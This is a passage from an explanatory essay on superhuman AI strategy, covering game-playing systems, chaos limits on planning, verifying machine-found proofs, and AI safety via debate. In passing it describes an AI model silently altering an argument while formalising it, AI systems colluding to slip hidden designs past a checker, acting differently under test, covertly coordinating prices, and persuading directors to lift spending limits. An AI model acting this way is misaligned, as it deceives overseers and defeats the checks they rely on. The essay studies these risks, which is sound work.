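Specialised systems are far ahead in games themselves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives engine ratings from April 2026. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a language model trained specifically on chess. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) and *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested general models against chess programs of limited strength.

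| System | Type | Approximate chess rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Chess program | 3652 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess program | 3444 |
| Llama network trained on chess | Narrow language model | 2630 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General language model | About level with Stockfish limited to 2200 |
| OpenAI's o3, with little reasoning | General language model | 758 |

The ratings come from different scales, so only large gaps mean much. Gemini also had help from Stockfish, which gave it a list of legal moves to choose from. The list alone doesn't explain its result, since a player choosing at random from such lists lost heavily to a much weaker opponent. General models have done worse in other tests. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 language models could beat the version of Maia that imitates people rated about 1100.

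General models are also uneven across games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models from early 2026 by having them play each other at chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game about spotting liars. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and did very well at Werewolf, but finished eighth of ten at poker. GPT-5.2 won the poker, with an advantage over every opponent, but came fourth at chess. The poker tournament included no specialised programs or people, so its results only show how the models compare with each other.

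Developers can also combine the two kinds of system. Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton built Queen, which they describe in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026). A network taken from Leela evaluates the position, and a small language model turns that evaluation into a move and reasons for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen has a rating of 2697, compared with 2987 for the chess network inside it. Without that network, the rest of Queen was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. That result exaggerates the difference because the language model had learned to rely on the network, but nearly all of Queen's chess skill evidently came from the narrow part.

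Diplomacy players spend much of the game talking, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites an analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, who found that Cicero won mostly through better strategy rather than better communication. A strong narrow planner with passable conversation may therefore do well even in a game that seems to call for breadth, at least when the board and the legal orders never change.

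There is much less evidence about how models would act as strategists outside games and simulations. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to each other's moves in scenarios about relations between countries. He concludes that such systems might exchange dozens of moves a day and drift towards conflict even when they are aware of the risk. Mazarr calls his evidence anecdotal, and it doesn't show whether the models' moves were good. If he is right about the pace, a system might outmanoeuvre a government just by acting before ministers have met.

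### When better planning gains little

Some events are so sensitive to small differences that no system can plan far ahead. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates this with a simplified pinball table, on which a ball bounces between three round discs. Let $R$ be the radius of each disc and $L$ the gap between them. If the ball is off course by a small distance $d_n$ before one bounce, it will be off course before the next by at least

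$$d_{n+1} = \frac{2L}{R}\,d_n.$$

The disc's curved edge turns a small error in the ball's position into an error in its direction, so the error in position grows as the ball travels. With discs 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart, the error becomes five times as large at every bounce. An error the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, which is enough for the ball to miss a disc. No amount of intelligence can overcome this limit, because quantum physics rules out measuring the ball's starting position and speed much more precisely.

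A person who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict the ball's path for only about three bounces. The best possible planner could therefore predict only eight or nine bounces more, however intelligent it was.

People can still become very good at pinball. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper, send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it, and repeat. They avoid the parts of the table where they can't predict the ball's path. This strategy is much better than a beginner's, and anyone can understand it.

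If an airline's market behaved like the discs, a precise twenty-year plan would fail no matter who made it, so neither a narrow nor a general system could gain much by planning that far ahead. The better strategist would keep cash in reserve, lease aircraft instead of buying them, and avoid bets that depend on the price of oil in ten years. A more capable system might still have a large advantage in the short run. It could also correct its course as events unfolded, just as a pinball player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would only need to predict one bounce at a time.

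Nobody has measured how chaotic business or diplomacy is in this sense, and some parts clearly aren't chaotic. Aircraft wear out on schedule, for example, and more people fly in August than in February. So chaos limits how far superhuman strategy can surpass human strategy in some areas, but we can't infer from this how close people already are to that limit.

### Which tasks a narrow system could cover

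An airline could safely expect a narrow system to become superhuman at setting fares. The airline sells seats on thousands of flights, learns within weeks what passengers were willing to pay, and has only a limited range of prices to choose from. Passengers are hard to predict individually but fairly easy to predict in large numbers. Setting timetables and buying fuel are similar problems. A system could do all this work without general knowledge of society.

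Predicting how the rival will respond is harder to do with a narrow system. There may be only a few dozen comparable cases, and the answer might depend on a speech in which the rival's chief executive promised never to abandon the airport. A system would have to read the speech and judge how likely the executive was to keep that promise.

The Kickstarter tournament suggests that general models can make judgements of this kind. A system trained on the many past Kickstarter campaigns might do even better, though the tournament didn't include one. But it would still have to understand a page of English about a drone or a coffee machine, so developers would probably build it from a general language model, and it would have broad knowledge despite its narrow task.

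Breadth seems hardest to avoid when negotiating for landing slots and when deciding whether to open the route. The airport's managers may bring up jobs, noise, a new terminal or the next election, and the airline might do better to spend the money on something unrelated to the route. Drexler would divide this work among many services. That may succeed for the parts, but the person or service that combines them has to weigh fares against politics.

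Even a system trained only to win landing slots would have to predict and persuade people better than the best human negotiators do, and those skills have many other uses.

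## Checking a strategy without understanding it

An airline might not care why a negotiating system's offer wins a landing slot, as long as it can confirm that the offer is good. People rely on many things this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. If checking were always enough, it would matter far less whether people can understand superhuman strategies, but a strategy is much harder to check than a single answer.

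### Easy to check, hard to find

Computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method needs eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. He gets the top-left entry of the result, for instance, by combining four of his seven products:

$$(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) + a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}) - (a_{11}+a_{12})b_{22} + (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}).$$

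Anyone who can multiply out brackets will find that most of this cancels, leaving $a_{11}b_{11}+a_{12}b_{21}$, which is correct. The check takes a few minutes and doesn't show how Strassen thought of it.

His method, used twice, multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which adapts AlphaZero's training to a one-player game, found a way to do it with 47 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Each of the 47 steps involves 48 yes-or-no choices about which entries to include, so there are $2^{2256}$ possible recipes. Checking one recipe means working out 4,096 sums, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. A person who took five minutes over each sum would need about two months. The check wouldn't show why 47 multiplications are enough, or whether 46 would be.

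Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^3$. Most researchers believe that some problems have answers that are fast to check but not fast to find, but nobody has proved it. This question, known as P versus NP, is the most famous in the field. Even if they are right, the gap between checking and finding may be smaller than they think. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it must take to find a solution to certain logical formulas. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that the company had a computer-checkable version of the proof a day after the model found it, but that experts had not yet reviewed the claim.

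### Verified results that few people understand

Computer-checkable proofs like this one use Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every step of an argument. A reader can rely on the proof without trusting whoever wrote it, as long as she trusts the checker and makes sure that the formal statement means what she thinks it means.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts concern 372 open problems and that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of them. About 42% come with a complete Lean proof. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard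 definition of the function from Lean's library. A number theorist can read those nine lines, run the checker and rely on the theorem without reading the manuscript.

The comparison is harder when a problem involves definitions that aren't in the library. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Papers without a Lean proof still depend entirely on readers to check them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one manuscript that also affected two related papers. OpenAI revised 14 others.

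Verifying a result doesn't make it understandable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the mathematician Melissa Lee, who wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes many of the recent papers from AI companies as almost impenetrable. OpenAI seems to accept that work remains, since its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises money for workshops and conferences on understanding the major results.

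A month earlier, the same model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Mathematicians who wanted to follow the argument turned to the written paper, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the formal Lean proof doesn't match it. For one estimate, the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version uses five and derives the estimate differently.

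They show how this can happen with a small example. Someone claims that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$, because it equals $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The claim is true, but the factorisation is wrong, since at $x=0$ the first expression gives 1 and the second gives −1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof, so the checker accepted the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

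Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the Navier–Stokes paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times. But mathematicians trying to learn from the paper can't rely on the Lean proof as confirmation that the paper is correct. Similarly, a company might confirm by trial that a system's superhuman strategy works, but still learn something false from the accompanying explanation.

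### Why strategies are harder to check

A winning strategy is harder to check than a multiplication recipe because it has to work against everything the opponent might do. A game of twenty turns, ten for each side, with ten legal moves at every turn, can go $10^{20}$ ways. A strategy for one player fixes her own moves but not her opponent's, so it still has to cover $10^{10}$, or ten billion, lines of play. Checking one line a minute during working hours would take more than 80,000 years.

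A strategy may also be a compact program, such as AlphaZero, that works out each move when it is needed. This solves the storage problem, but somebody still has to consider every reply to be certain that the program always wins. Winning a hundred-game match doesn't give that certainty, because it tests only a hundred lines of play. KataGo, for example, won many games before anyone found the ring attack.

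Mathematicians have proved that there is no general way around this for some games. Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so they study chess on boards of $n \times n$ squares and ask how the work of deciding who wins from a given position grows with $n$. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that this problem is exponential-time complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. This means that a computer can solve the problem in exponential time, and that every other problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into a position in the game. Some of those problems are known to need exponential time, so deciding who wins at chess or Go on an $n \times n$ board does too, and the proof doesn't rely on the unproven belief that finding a solution is harder than checking one.

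The theorem is about the hardest positions on ever larger boards, so it doesn't rule out a short, checkable winning strategy for standard chess. It also leaves open whether each win could have a proof that is quick to check, though few researchers expect that.

Checkers is an example of what a full check can involve. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that the game is a draw with perfect play. Checkers has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions, but the proof took only about $10^{14}$ calculations. To show that a player can guarantee at least a draw, the program had to find only one good move for her in each position, though it had to account for every move her opponent could make. It also used tables of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. The work began in 1989 and used up to about 200 computers at once.

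The resulting program can't lose from the starting position. People can rely on that if they trust the software and the machines it ran on. But nobody could read the proof, and it doesn't teach a player how to draw.

### One line of play

Schaeffer's computers had to cover every reply because nobody was there to pick out the dangerous ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests giving that job to an opponent. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trained to win, and this training doesn't need a stock of known answers, unlike the prover-verifier training in school mathematics.

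Suppose Alice claims that White can force a win in the following three-move game, and Bob denies it.

| White's first move | Black's reply | If White then plays left | If White then plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | White wins | Black wins |
| Left | Right | Black wins | White wins |
| Right | Left | White wins | White wins |
| Right | Right | Black wins | Black wins |

Alice is right. If White starts by going left, White can win whichever way Black replies. But the judge can't see the table and only knows how to recognise a finished game. So Alice plays White and Bob plays Black. Alice goes left, Bob goes left, Alice goes left again, and White wins. The judge has seen one ending out of eight and decides for Alice.

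That is good evidence only if Bob is a strong player. If one ending were changed so that Black also won after left, right, right, White could no longer force a win. Bob could prove this by replying to left with right, but if he replied with left, Alice would win the debate and the judge would accept a false claim. Alice's skill matters too, because in the original game she would lose a debate about a true claim if she started with right.

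In the twenty-turn game, the judge would read twenty moves instead of ten billion lines. She would learn who can win but not how, because she would not see how the winner would answer the opponent's other possible moves.

The method also works for questions that don't look like games. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. There are 78,498 primes below a million. If Alice says 78,500, Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. At least one of her two answers must be false, so Bob picks that half and asks again. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can see that Bob is right by checking whether that number is prime, without counting all the primes.

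In general, the judge can settle any statement of the form

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots),$$

which means that Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next move, and so on, until a quick test $H$ decides in her favour. Irving and colleagues point out that, with perfect play and a polynomial number of moves, this covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge working alone in polynomial time could only check answers that come with a short proof.

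The limit on the number of moves is important. Generalised chess and Go are exponential-time complete partly because a game can last for exponentially many moves, which is too long for a judge to read. The theorem covers Go with a limit on moves. Professional games rarely last more than 400 moves, though mathematicians have constructed artificial ones with over $10^{47}$. If a question would take too long to settle, Alice can say so and try to prove it by keeping the game going until it reaches the limit.

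### What the debaters and the judge need

The theorem assumes perfect debaters, and real ones may share a blind spot. Two copies of KataGo debating a position with a ring-shaped group might both have rated the group as safe, and the judge would have had no reason to doubt them. The theorem also assumes a judge who never gets the final test wrong. A computer judge can apply the rules of Go reliably, but human judges tend to accept weak arguments for things they already believe.

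A judge may also have to rule on an argument that uses terms she doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one step about "forgetful functors". The judge might see that the step follows logically without knowing what a forgetful functor is. Lean's checker verifies proofs this way, but it is an open question whether people can do it well. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about the idea.

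Another problem is that the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In practice, Alice might produce a thousand-step argument with one mistake that neither she nor Bob can find. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, but any single step he challenges will almost certainly be correct. Finding the mistake could take him exponentially longer than it took Alice to write the argument.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest side can win with only a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one version, Alice writes out all her reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

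They extend this to matters of opinion. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She has to estimate what share of people would agree that the flaw exists, say three-quarters. If Bob objects, the organisers ask a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

The number of human judgements needed can be fixed and still be large. It depends on $K$, which measures how much the conclusion can shift when people's answers shift slightly. With $K = 1$, a change of one percentage point in the answers moves the probability of the conclusion by at most one point, and the published protocol would need about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. Presumably nobody tried to make that number small, since the aim was to show that it needn't grow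 as the argument gets longer.

The more serious restriction is that people must be able to check the whole argument themselves, given enough time. A long legal contract meets this condition, but a system that recognises a good plan the way AlphaZero's network recognises a good position does not, because it gives no written steps for Bob to attack.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a follow-up to that work, addresses the hidden mistake by having Bob give a probability for each of Alice's claims, so he no longer has to find the mistake. If exactly one of her thousand steps is wrong and he can't tell which, he can call every step 99.9% likely to be right and still reject the conclusion. The guarantee needs a stability assumption, roughly that a true answer has some supporting argument that still holds when these probabilities are slightly off. It also covers only almost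 all questions. That may be good enough for training a system, but a plan that people can only try once could be among the exceptions.

### Where there is no board

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few real problems are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If two systems debate whether an airline should open a route, Bob can't play the rival airline's reply as he could play Black's in chess. He can only say that the rival would cut its fares by 40%, and Alice can say that it wouldn't. No rule settles which of them is right, so the judge has to rely on what she knows about airlines and the people who run them.

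The debate can't end with a final score either. Unless the directors agree on how to weigh growth against losses, the judge couldn't determine who won even with a perfect forecast.

Researchers can also test a Go program through repeated play, because a program that loses can start a new game. That is how they found KataGo's weakness and tested the repairs. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, on the MIRI site, attributes most of the danger of advanced AI to the lack of second chances. He argues that people can learn from failures of weaker systems, but not from the first failure that kills everyone.

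He also doubts that people could keep two very capable systems opposed to each other. In his example, one system designs nanotechnology and another checks it. The designer could hide something in the design that would later share the gains with the checker, and the checker would notice it and let it through. Only one side can win the debate game, so the systems gain nothing by cooperating within it, but they might gain something outside it. His example requires systems that can read each other's intentions far better than people can, so this problem would matter much less for two weaker systems arguing about an airline's accounts.

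Yudkowsky claims that people couldn't check any plan powerful enough to save the world, partly because it would use facts they don't know. Mathematics shows that people can check something even when it relies on facts they didn't know. Nobody knew how to prove the result about the zeta function's zeros, yet people can verify the proof, because what it has to establish can be stated exactly in nine lines. Nobody can define "the route succeeds and causes no serious harm" that briefly and exactly, let alone a safe way of stopping every dangerous AI project in the world. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger where it rests on how little people know about the consequences of acting in the real world. Christiano's point that checking is usually easier than finding is less reassuring there.

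### Trials, stages and limits

People rarely check all the consequences of a human plan before they start. They try it on a small scale, commit to it gradually and limit what they can lose. None of this requires them to understand why the plan works.

Trials catch common failures more reliably than rare ones. If $n$ independent trials all go well, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. At that confidence level, a hundred successful trials show only that the rate is below about 3%, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million. The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the strategy will be used. A rival airline may ignore one extra flight a week but start a price war over ten, and a capable system might behave differently if it could tell that it was being tested.

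Carrying out a strategy in stages limits losses when problems show up early. Suppose the airline plans to spend \$100 million on a bad route in five equal stages, with a 50% chance after each stage of noticing the problem and stopping. Its average loss is about \$39 million. But if the rival waits until the airline has moved all its aircraft before responding, every stage looks fine and the airline loses the full \$100 million.

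A limit on spending would still hold in that case, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing anything. But it only covers losses that somebody thought to limit. If the system raised profits by quietly coordinating fares with the rival's system, the fine could be far larger than the budget for the route. The airline would also need to ensure the system couldn't talk the directors into raising the limit, which is a concern with a system trained to out-negotiate people.

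These partial checks may well be enough for an airline, since it can survive a bad route and try another. They offer much less protection when a strategy can be tried at full scale only once. If a system proposed to destroy the world's AI chips with tiny machines, people could watch the machines destroy ten chips in a laboratory and still know very little about what they would do once released to find and destroy the rest.
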